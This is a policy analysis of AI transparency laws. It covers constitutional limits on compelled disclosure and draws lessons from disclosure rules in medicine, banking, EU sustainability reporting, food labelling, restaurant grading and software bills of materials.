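Neither Perault nor Latham & Watkins gives cost figures, though Latham & Watkins expects the Code's safety chapter to take significant administrative effort. The claims that reporting is ruinous for startups and that it is trivial therefore both rest mostly on reasoning about who does what work.

A useful estimate would separate the cost of testing from the cost of reporting. Recruiting experts for a virology trial can take months, while writing down how many took part takes a minute. In a made-up example, a developer that ran 30 evaluations spends two hours reporting the basic facts of each one and another 40 hours on legal and technical review. At $200 an hour, those 100 hours cost $20,000. That is 0.02% of a $100 million training run but 2% of a $1 million one, which illustrates Perault's point about fixed costs. At that price, a short factual list is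 probably affordable for anyone near the frontier. Long written risk assessments would cost more, because each sentence is a judgment that a lawyer will want to review.

New York also charges large developers, but not smaller ones, a share of what it costs the state to administer the law.

### Can an American state compel these answers?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to a disclosure law:

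- Strict scrutiny is the default. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome.

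A version number fits the lenient test well, but a company's opinion on whether its model could help cause a catastrophe does not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has blocked one state law that made online services report on risks to children and another that made social media companies report on how they moderate contested topics such as hate speech. Perault adds that, in the children's case, the court applied the First Amendment even to reports that go only to the government. Confidential filing therefore doesn't remove the First Amendment problem.

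The court's most relevant recent decision concerns California's climate disclosure laws. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that requiring them to report emissions from suppliers and customers, or climate-related financial risk, was likely unconstitutional. The reports it allowed were factual and concerned the company's own conduct. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the risk reports demanded "subjective ideological assessments". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain events and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

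A developer's own test results resemble a factory's data on its own emissions, because they record what happened when the company ran its model. An estimate of how likely the model is to cause mass casualties is closer to the climate risk report. SB 53's four summaries fall somewhere in between, because they include the results of assessments but also assessments of catastrophic risk as the state defines it. California could argue that the company designs those assessments itself and that AI safety is less politically charged than climate policy, but a court might not accept either argument.

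The court accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting of companies' own emissions cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%, but found no relevant evidence that reporting suppliers' and customers' emissions would reduce them. A state would therefore find it easier to defend an AI disclosure law if it could show that reporting changes how developers test or what buyers choose.

AB 2013 is the first AI transparency law to face this kind of challenge. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that it probably regulates commercial speech because it gives the public information "necessary to determine whether they will use" a model (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer*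 standard, and warned that xAI might still win as the case develops.

xAI appealed, and on 18 November, nine days after the climate decision, it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's refusal. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law stays in force in the meantime. The climate decision probably helps California, since most of AB 2013's twelve items ask for facts about the developer's own product. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, although opponents of the suit think xAI is unlikely to win. Courts in New York and Illinois belong to other federal circuits and wouldn't have to follow it.

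Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect each disclosure to a product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed question. In the climate case, the appeals court left a lower court to decide whether the unlawful part of the emissions law can be separated from the rest. If it can't, the factual reporting requirement may be struck down too. So a legislature that wants both facts about tests and opinions about risk should put them in separate provisions and state that each remains valid if the other is struck down.

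## What can be learned from disclosure rules in medicine?

Many of the disclosure rules a regulator might impose on AI developers have already been tried in American medicine. The US government required fixed fields describing hospital algorithms, then decided to repeal them after less than two years, partly because it saw no evidence that anyone read them. Public registration of drug trials lets outsiders catch researchers who change what they are measuring, but many sponsors have posted their results late or not at all. Publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients may have improved surgery, but it probably also led some surgeons to avoid sicker patients.

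### The 31 fields for hospital algorithms

A sepsis alert is software that monitors patients' records and warns staff of a possible life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested one made by the records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected by chance. At the alert threshold the study examined, the tool missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

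A hospital choosing such a tool needs to know whether anyone has tested it outside the hospitals whose data trained it. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for electronic health records, published its HTI-1 rule, which made this a mandatory field (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some programmes of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The rule therefore reached nearly all hospitals. In a 2021 survey cited by ONC (2025), 96% had a certified system.

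From January 2025, certified health record software had to support 31 disclosure fields, called "source attributes", for predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. Sixteen of the fields cover who made and funded the tool, its output, purpose and limits, its training data, and the developer's approach to fairness. The other fifteen cover validation, performance and upkeep.

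| Subject | Fields | Could the company answer "not available"? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside validation | Where the test took place; who ran it; how representative the patients were; how it worked | Yes |
| Performance on data from the same source as the training data | Validity; fairness | No |
| Performance on data from another source | Validity; fairness | Yes |
| Effect on patients | References to studies of outcomes such as deaths or length of stay | Yes |
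| Monitoring | How, and how often, the developer checks validity; the same for fairness | No |
| Performance on the hospital's own data | Validity; fairness | Yes |
| Updates | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | Yes |

HTI-1 separated the duty to provide a field from the duty to fill it in. A health records company had to build all 31 fields into its software, but had to fill them in only for tools it supplied itself. If a hospital added another firm's tool, hospital staff could enter the information but didn't have to.

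Even for its own tools, a company could answer "not available" in 11 of the 15 fields in the table. A vendor that had never tested its sepsis alert on outside data could comply by saying so, and buyers would at least be warned. The performance fields were less useful for comparing tools, because the rule didn't say how to measure validity. One vendor could report the measure that Wong and colleagues used, while another could report the share of sepsis cases its tool caught.

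### Why the government repealed them

In December 2025, less than a year after the fields came into use, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove all of them and end a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Certified software would still have to let hospitals use such tools but would no longer have to describe them.

ONC's main reason was that the fields didn't seem to work. Software companies had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them while treating patients. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened any of the fields, or that the fields had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it had estimated that better sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that the expected benefits weren't appearing.

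The companies also objected that the duties applied to makers of certified records software but not to many other firms selling similar tools, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. Politics also played a part, as President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety and directed agencies to review actions taken under it.

The lack of evidence that people used the fields is a weaker argument than it sounds. Hospitals don't replace their software every year, so few would have used the fields to choose a new tool in the first eleven months. Records of who opened a field would mostly be in hospitals' and vendors' own systems. Without a published count, ONC couldn't tell whether nobody read a field or people read it without reporting it.

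Clinicians were also probably the wrong readers to judge the fields by. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the fields, and that some identified the real readers as hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. However, *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* points out that the burden of evaluating the information falls on health care providers. As a compromise, the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026), a doctors' association, recommended an alternative framework based on risk if ONC thought the fields needed changing. The California Attorney General (2026) argued for transparency that would help officials regulate these tools and enforce the law.

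ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal, but the final rule cuts only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still repeals the AI fields, which officials called "model cards". The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which gives little indication of what the 31 fields cost.

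Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

Several of the validation fields would suit AI evaluations with little change. "Who ran the test?" and "Did the test data come from a different source than the training data?" make as much sense for a chatbot as for a sepsis alert. Validity is harder to carry over. Doctors usually find out whether a patient had sepsis, so a hospital can check the alert's predictions. AI evaluators have no comparable record for checking whether a model that scored 70% on a virology test could have helped someone make a weapon.

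The repeal also suggests that a regulator should decide at the start who each field is for, and then check whether those people use it. It could ask a sample of buyers each year which fields they had read and whether any had changed a decision. This would cost little and give the regulator evidence to consider when companies asked for repeal.

### Registering a trial before its results are known

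HTI-1 did not address tests that a company ran but never reported. Drug trials had long had the same problem. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published journal articles. Journals published all but one of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished, wrote up 11 as if they were positive, and reported only three as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files.

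Congress responded to such problems in 2007 by expanding the reporting requirements for ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The law covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, except those at the earliest stage of testing. The sponsor, usually a company or university, must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Leading medical journals are stricter, and since 2005 have generally refused to publish trials that weren't registered before enrolment began. The sponsor must also post the trial's results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, though it can get more time if the product is awaiting approval.

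Registering a trial in advance works because researchers must state what they plan to measure before they know the results. Suppose a company tests a useless drug for anxiety and measures ten outcomes, such as sleep, heart rate and days off work. If the outcomes are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The company could then publish that outcome as the one it had meant to study. If it had registered a different primary outcome, anyone could compare the registry entry with the published paper and see the switch. The registry also keeps every earlier version of an entry, so any later change to the plan is visible.

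This works only if the registered outcome is precise. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011), in *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, use anxiety to illustrate four levels of detail:

- the general subject, anxiety
- the instrument, such as the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale
- the measure, such as each patient's change in score since the start
- the way of combining patients, such as the share whose score fell by at least half

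A researcher who registers only "anxiety" as the outcome can still try several scales and cut-offs and report whichever gives the best result. The registration form also has a field for when the researcher will take the measurement, since a drug might look good after four weeks but useless after twelve.

Outcome switching continued despite registration. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered or published plans. In 58 of them, they found problems that they thought needed correcting. On average, each trial report added about five outcomes without identifying them as new. They wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. Registration had made the switches detectable, but someone still had to compare the documents, and editors often didn't act when they could have.

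Registration may still have made the reporting of results more honest. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large trials funded by the US heart and lung institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Of the 25 later trials, all of which were registered, only 2 did. Other things had also changed, though. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

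### A deadline that nobody enforced

The main evidence on compliance comes from DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. They followed all 4,209 trials whose results they identified as due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for 964 (23%), and had posted none for the remaining 1,523 (36%). Compliance did not improve after July 2018.

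Companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. Commercial secrecy therefore can't be the main explanation for the missing results. A large drug company has staff to file these reports, while a university may leave the task to a professor who has moved on to another project. This fits Perault's argument that paperwork burdens small organisations most, but it also suggests that the leading AI companies could comply easily.

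In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020, and found that about half had reported late or not at all. NIH had kept funding new research by some of those responsible.

The law lets the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but the agency didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and it had not yet fined anyone. But even mild enforcement seems to work. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) found that most sponsors who received a preliminary warning letter submitted their missing information soon afterwards. The FDA had sent only a few dozen of these letters, although well over a thousand trials were overdue.

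The registry's fixed fields make failures to report easy to count. Because each entry contains a completion date in a standard format, Goldacre's group could build a website that automatically lists overdue trials and names their sponsors. An AI regulator could do the same with release dates and missing reports at almost no cost. Under SB 53, by contrast, an outsider has to find each report on the company's website and decide whether it counts as a summary.

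Medicine's practice of registering trials before they start is harder to copy for AI. A drug company can't secretly run a 500-patient trial and register it after seeing the result, because ethics boards, hospitals and patients would all know about it. But an AI developer can run most benchmarks privately in an afternoon, so registering an evaluation proves little unless someone can show that the developer hadn't already seen the result.

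### Death rates for heart surgeons

New York has published death rates after coronary bypass surgery for hospitals since 1990 and for individual surgeons since 1991, when the newspaper Newsday won a court case to obtain them. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. These "report cards" differ from trial registries in that they rank named people on a single measure, much as a safety leaderboard would rank AI developers.

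A raw death rate would be unfair to surgeons who take the sickest patients, so New York adjusts for risk. A statistical model uses facts such as age and heart function to estimate how many of a surgeon's patients would have died under average care. The published figure is then

risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reported that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which, unlike New York, published no report cards. At least some of New York's improvement would probably have happened without the report cards.

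Few patients used the figures. Only 12% of the Pennsylvania bypass patients surveyed in *Use of Public Performance Reports* (Schneider and Epstein, 1998) had known about the state's guide before surgery, and fewer than 1% both knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had influenced them much. Surgeons and hospitals seem to have paid more attention. In New York, 20% of the worst-rated quarter of surgeons moved away or stopped practising within two years, compared with 5% of the best-rated quarter, according to *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006). So disclosure can change an industry even if the public ignores it, which is another reason not to judge HTI-1 by how many clinicians opened a field at the bedside.

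### Did surgeons turn away sicker patients?

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that report cards shifted surgery towards healthier patients. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Data on surgical patients alone would have hidden the problem, because surgeons had chosen which patients to operate on. The researchers therefore also followed elderly people who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, and judged how sick each had been by the hospital care they had used in the previous year.

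After the report cards appeared, more heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but the increase was among the healthier ones. Sicker patients were more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. But overall, costs rose and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

*The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) also used Medicare records but found no sign that New York's elderly had lost access to surgery. Fewer left the state for bypass surgery, and death rates after it fell faster than in the country as a whole. The two papers conflict less than they may seem to, because the total number of operations can rise while the sickest patients get fewer. But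 Dranove and colleagues could judge how sick patients were only from billing records, and their data end only a few years after the first report cards.

Surgeons' own accounts support the finding that they avoided sicker patients. In Schneider and Epstein's 1996 survey, 63% of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate, but they were also admitting to something unflattering. Some avoidance of sicker patients seems likely, but the total effect on health remains uncertain.

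### Why risk adjustment didn't prevent it

Perfect risk adjustment would remove the incentive to refuse sick patients, but surgeons can see risks that the statistical model leaves out. Suppose the state's average death rate is 3%, and a surgeon of average skill has 150 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death and 50 frail patients with an 8% risk. On average, seven of the 200 will die. Now suppose the model doesn't capture all of the frailty, so it estimates the frail patients' risk at only 4%.

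| Situation | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone; the model sees the full risk | 7 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Operates on everyone; the model misses half the frail patients' risk | 7 | 5 | 4.2% |
| Refuses the frail patients | 3 | 3 | 3.0% |

With the flawed model, the surgeon can cut her published rate from 4.2% to 3.0% without getting any better at surgery.

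A surgeon can also improve her risk-adjusted death rate by making her patients look sicker on paper, which raises the number of expected deaths. In New York, hospitals supplied the data the state used to adjust their scores. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991, and the share recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Some of this may have been more careful record-keeping, but patients' health can hardly have changed that much in two years.

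An AI developer can similarly drop test questions it considers faulty, exclude runs that crashed, or stop running the tests on which its model looks most dangerous. A regulator could require it to report how many tasks it planned, how many it ran, and why it excluded the rest, so that readers can work out the score over all the planned tasks. This resembles how Dranove and colleagues counted every heart attack patient, not just those who had surgery. A developer that skips a dangerous subject altogether has no tasks to count, so it would also need to list the risks it didn't test for.

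The surgeons' experience is also a reason not to publish a single safety score adjusted for difficulty or effort. The adjustment would depend on facts that the developer knows best and has a reason to distort, such as how hard its testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities. If the developer instead published the raw score beside the number of attempts, the tools and the hours spent, readers would have more work to do, but exaggerating one of these facts would not automatically improve the score.

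## What can be learned from disclosure rules in finance, food and software?

Experience with disclosure rules in finance, food and software mostly favors a short list of precisely defined fields. Bank regulators introduced fixed templates after free-form reports proved hard to compare in the 2008 financial crisis. The EU asked companies for more than a thousand facts about sustainability, then cut the list by over 70%. Nutrition labels are comparable only because laboratories measure the same quantity in the same way. The evidence for using a single overall grade is much weaker. A reanalysis did not support a well-known finding that restaurant grades reduced hospitalizations in Los Angeles.

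### Fixed and flexible templates for banks

In 2004, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for internationally active banks, introduced public disclosure rules called Pillar 3 but provided no templates. Calver and Owladi (2017), in *Pillar 3 disclosures*, explain that banks could therefore present information as they chose, which made banks harder to compare and made it easier for them to obscure information. After the financial crisis, the Committee concluded that investors had lacked the comparable information they needed to judge whether a bank had enough capital.

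The Basel Committee's *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015) introduced 40 templates and tables, half with a fixed format and half with a flexible one. Fixed templates are for numbers that are essential for analysing a bank's capital, while flexible ones are for information that is useful but less central. The list has since grown to 82, with 46 fixed and 36 flexible, according to the Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025).

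The fixed template OV1 covers risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and investments multiplied by percentages that reflect their risk. Loans of €100 million with a 50% weight count as €50 million, and the bank normally needs capital worth 8% of that, or €4 million. Every bank fills in the same numbered rows each quarter and puts the previous quarter's figures next to the new ones. Some cells must equal cells in other templates, so a wrong number may show up as a mismatch.

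The flexible template LI1 matches the items in a bank's published accounts to the risk categories that regulators use. Its rows must follow the bank's own accounts, and not all banks divide up their accounts in the same way. The bank must still give as much detail as the standard layout would.

The template most like an AI evaluation, CR9, is also flexible. Some banks use their own statistical models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and CR9 compares those estimates with actual defaults. If a bank put a group of borrowers at a 2% risk and 4% of them defaulted in an average year, readers can see that the model was too optimistic. Under the Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements*, each jurisdiction decides how to group the loans, but the standard defines every column and requires at least five years of default rates, along with the share of the bank's risk-weighted assets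 that the tested models cover. An AI form could similarly leave the choice of tests open but require the same facts about each one, along with the share of its evaluations that the developer has reported.

Pillar 3 also has rules for omitted information. A bank may delete an irrelevant row from a fixed template, but it can't renumber the others, so readers can see that a row is missing. A bank that withholds a confidential item must give more general information in its place and explain why it withheld the item.

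The Basel Committee now wants banks to publish most of the numbers in a machine-readable format and to enter "na" instead of deleting rows. It defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can process easily "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost", and it would supply a common set of labels. Illinois's AI law has neither a definition nor labels. The Committee would leave narrative disclosures as searchable PDFs, because early feedback suggested that structuring them would be a lot of work for little benefit.

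Fixed templates made bank reports longer. For credit risk, the old rules had five flexible tables, while the 2015 rules had five plus ten fixed templates. Calver and Owladi found that the reports of Britain's six largest banks and building societies had grown steadily since the financial crisis, and they warn that too much data can obscure the useful parts.

Bank regulators also had an easier job than AI regulators will have. The capital rules already define risk-weighted assets, and banks have to calculate them whether or not they publish them. AI regulators would have to write the definitions as well as the disclosure form.

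### The EU's thousand sustainability datapoints

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, adopted in 2023, show that a very long disclosure list may later be simplified. They originally had 1,073 datapoints, according to Mondaq's *EFRAG delivers simplified ESRS to EU Commission* (2025). Datapoints are much the same as fields. One, for example, is the amount of greenhouse gases that a company emits directly, in tonnes.

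In 2025, EFRAG, the association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, reviewed every datapoint in the EU's sustainability reporting standards for its usefulness in decisions. Its first draft, published in July, had 57% fewer mandatory datapoints and no voluntary ones (EFRAG, 2025). By December, the cut in mandatory datapoints had reached 61%, leaving 320. EFRAG's *Briefing the draft list of datapoints and draft XBRL taxonomy* (2026) puts the final number at about 300. The European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026) gives the official cuts as over 60% of mandatory datapoints and over 70% of all datapoints.

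The two percentages differ because the original total included voluntary datapoints. If 320 mandatory datapoints remained after a 61% cut, about 820 of the original 1,073 were mandatory. "Mandatory" is a little misleading, since companies only have to report information that is material, meaning important enough to affect readers' decisions, so few companies can have had to report all 820.

The Commission adopted the shorter standards on 3 July 2026. According to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected before their scrutiny period ended on 4 September, so only publication in the EU's Official Journal remained. Companies must use the new standards for financial years starting in 2027 and may use them a year early.

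The cuts followed the policy in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) of removing the least important datapoints and favouring numbers over narrative. Some subjects also became narrower. For example, companies no longer have to report metrics on secondary microplastics, which form when larger pieces of plastic break down. They have to report only substantiated human rights incidents, and they may omit information that would seriously harm their commercial position. A separate law reduced the number of companies that have to report.

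EFRAG's December draft would cut mandatory datapoints by 61%, but EFRAG estimated that it would cut companies' reporting costs by an average of only 34% over five years. One reason is that some costs, such as working out what is material, don't depend much on the number of datapoints. The number of fields is therefore a poor measure of the burden. An AI regulator might save developers very little by dropping ten one-line facts about each test if it kept one long risk assessment.

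Debates over disclosure rules can be lopsided because savings are easier to estimate than benefits. EFRAG put the savings at €3.7 billion over the five years, or about €4.7 billion including companies' suppliers and customers, but it assessed the benefits to readers mainly in words because they are hard to quantify. The American health officials who repealed the 31 fields for hospital algorithms also estimated the savings but had no measure of the benefits.

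Many companies wanted the European Commission to cut its sustainability rules, and most of the objections came from people who use the companies' reports. In February 2025, a group of investors managing about €6.6 trillion urged the Commission to preserve the main parts of the rules. Civil society groups complained about how the Commission had prepared the wider package of cuts, and in November 2025 the European Ombudsman found that its shortcuts amounted to maladministration.

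Starting with a short list and adding to it would have been better, since companies that had already built systems for the old datapoints now have to change them. But the way EFRAG cut datapoints is worth copying. It studied companies' first reports and the questions they had sent in, then judged the datapoints one by one.

### Investor reporting applied to AI

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, has adapted this kind of corporate reporting to AI. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July for testing, is for any company that develops, deploys or uses AI. Both a model's developer and a bank that buys the model to assess loan applications could use it. The draft is meant to help companies apply existing reporting standards, including the European ones, none of which has a section on AI. It creates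 no new standard or legal duty.

It makes ten recommendations under four headings that are common in investor reporting.

| Heading | Recommendations | What the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 2 | How the board oversees AI, and what managers are responsible for |
| Strategy | 3 | Effects on the business and its finances; effects on people and the environment; the views of those affected |
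| Managing impacts, risks and opportunities | 2 | How the company identifies and ranks them, and what it does about them |
| Metrics and targets | 3 | How it tracks whether its approach works, what it measures, and what it aims for |

These are subjects rather than fields. The draft suggests "Measures of AI model, product, or system performance" as one kind of metric, but it doesn't explicitly request test results or mention versions or the number of attempts. Partnership on AI explains that metrics for AI's impacts and risks are at an early stage and that many of these effects aren't suited to being expressed as numbers. This is fair for effects such as a company's impact on job quality, but less so for a test that already produces a score.

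The draft also tells companies to disregard any requirement that would produce immaterial information. Suppose a developer finds that its model gave dangerous biological advice in one test run out of 200, and then adds a filter that stops it. The finding might not change what an investor would pay for the shares, so the company could leave it out of its financial report, even though a biosecurity official would want to know about it. The draft recognises a second kind of materiality, based on effects on people and the environment, but the company still decides what is material. Leaving that decision to the company is a reasonable way to keep an annual report short, but it would be a bad rule for basic facts about a safety test, because a developer could decide that an awkward result wasn't material.

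An annex to the draft rates how useful each kind of report is to six kinds of reader. Model reports get the top rating for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but only the middle rating for investors. So the draft points readers to model reports for details of tests. The draft is more useful for facts about the company, and one of its questions would make a good disclosure field: "What thresholds trigger Board attention, executive intervention, or public disclosure?"

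### Why nutrition labels are comparable

Advocates often call for a "nutrition label" for AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers have adopted this comparison without enough attention to research on which disclosures work. American food labels took their standard form in 1994, under a law passed in 1990, and they depend on rules about what to measure and how.

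Suppose a soup label lists 500 milligrams of sodium per serving. To check it, the FDA takes one can from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases, mixes the contents and measures the sodium by an approved method, which should give nearly the same result in any competent laboratory. The label breaks the law if the result is more than 20% above the declared figure, which here means over 600 milligrams.

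The FDA also sets the reference amounts that companies use to determine serving sizes. Without them, a company could halve the calories on its label by halving the serving, much as an AI developer can change a model's score by changing the number of attempts it gets.

Some measurements on food labels are conventions. Laboratories usually estimate protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying by a standard factor, normally 6.25. The true ratio varies between foods, but using the same method keeps products comparable. With a shared method, however, cheats also know which measurement to target. In 2008, Chinese suppliers were found to have added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. About 300,000 children fell ill.

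Most AI evaluations lack a shared measurement procedure like the ones laboratories use for nutrition labels. GPT-6 Astra's highest score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, was about 5.7 times its lowest. A benchmark run in one fixed setup comes closer to a laboratory method. For most other evaluations, readers couldn't compare a figure such as "biological risk: 60%" across models, even if it appeared in a box like a nutrition label.

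There is decent evidence that food labels changed behaviour. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied supermarket sales of salad dressings before and after labels became compulsory. All the low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the fattier ones didn't. Once every bottle needed one, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Evidently many shoppers had not guessed that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, although according to the unravelling argument they should have.

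Companies also changed their recipes. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies of various kinds of label. Labelling was associated with 64% less artificial trans fat and 9% less sodium in products, but no significant change in calories or saturated fat. Trans fat was also getting a lot of bad publicity at the time, so labels probably don't explain the whole reduction. Still, companies could replace trans fat, and a specific number on the packet gave them a reason to.

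### One letter in a restaurant window

Restaurant hygiene grades are simpler still. In January 1998, soon after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window. An inspection score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grade cards appeared and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. It also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions by 20%. The result became a standard example of simple disclosure working.

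Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed the health effect in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The 20% reduction did not hold up when they added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. When they ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

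That last test leaves little reason to believe the original health finding. Inspection scores also rose, but that doesn't establish that kitchens got cleaner, because inspectors knew that a point or two could decide whether a restaurant got an A. An earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), covered over 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the letter. In New York, a restaurant's score poorly predicted its score at the next inspection.

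Letter grades also focus attention on the cut-offs. If an A requires 90 points, a restaurant that scores 89 has a strong reason to argue with the inspector, while one that scores 91 would display the same grade if it improved to 99. If a regulator graded AI models from A to C, a developer just below a cut-off would have a similar reason to rerun the test until its model scored above the cut-off by chance. Publishing the score and the number of runs would make this much easier to spot.

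### The seven fields of a software bill of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components inside a program. It is useful because most software contains parts that other people wrote. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free component, and many companies struggled to find which of their systems contained it. With an SBOM for each product, they could have searched the lists for Log4j.

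In May 2021, President Biden ordered the government to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). NTIA, the agency that later compared AI developers' disclosures, published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials* that July. The document lists seven data fields.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who makes the component |
| Component name | What the supplier calls it |
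| Version | Which release it is |
| Other unique identifiers | Codes for looking it up in databases |
| Dependency relationship | Which piece of software includes it |
| Author of the SBOM data | Who wrote the entry, who may not be the supplier |
| Timestamp | When the author put the data together |

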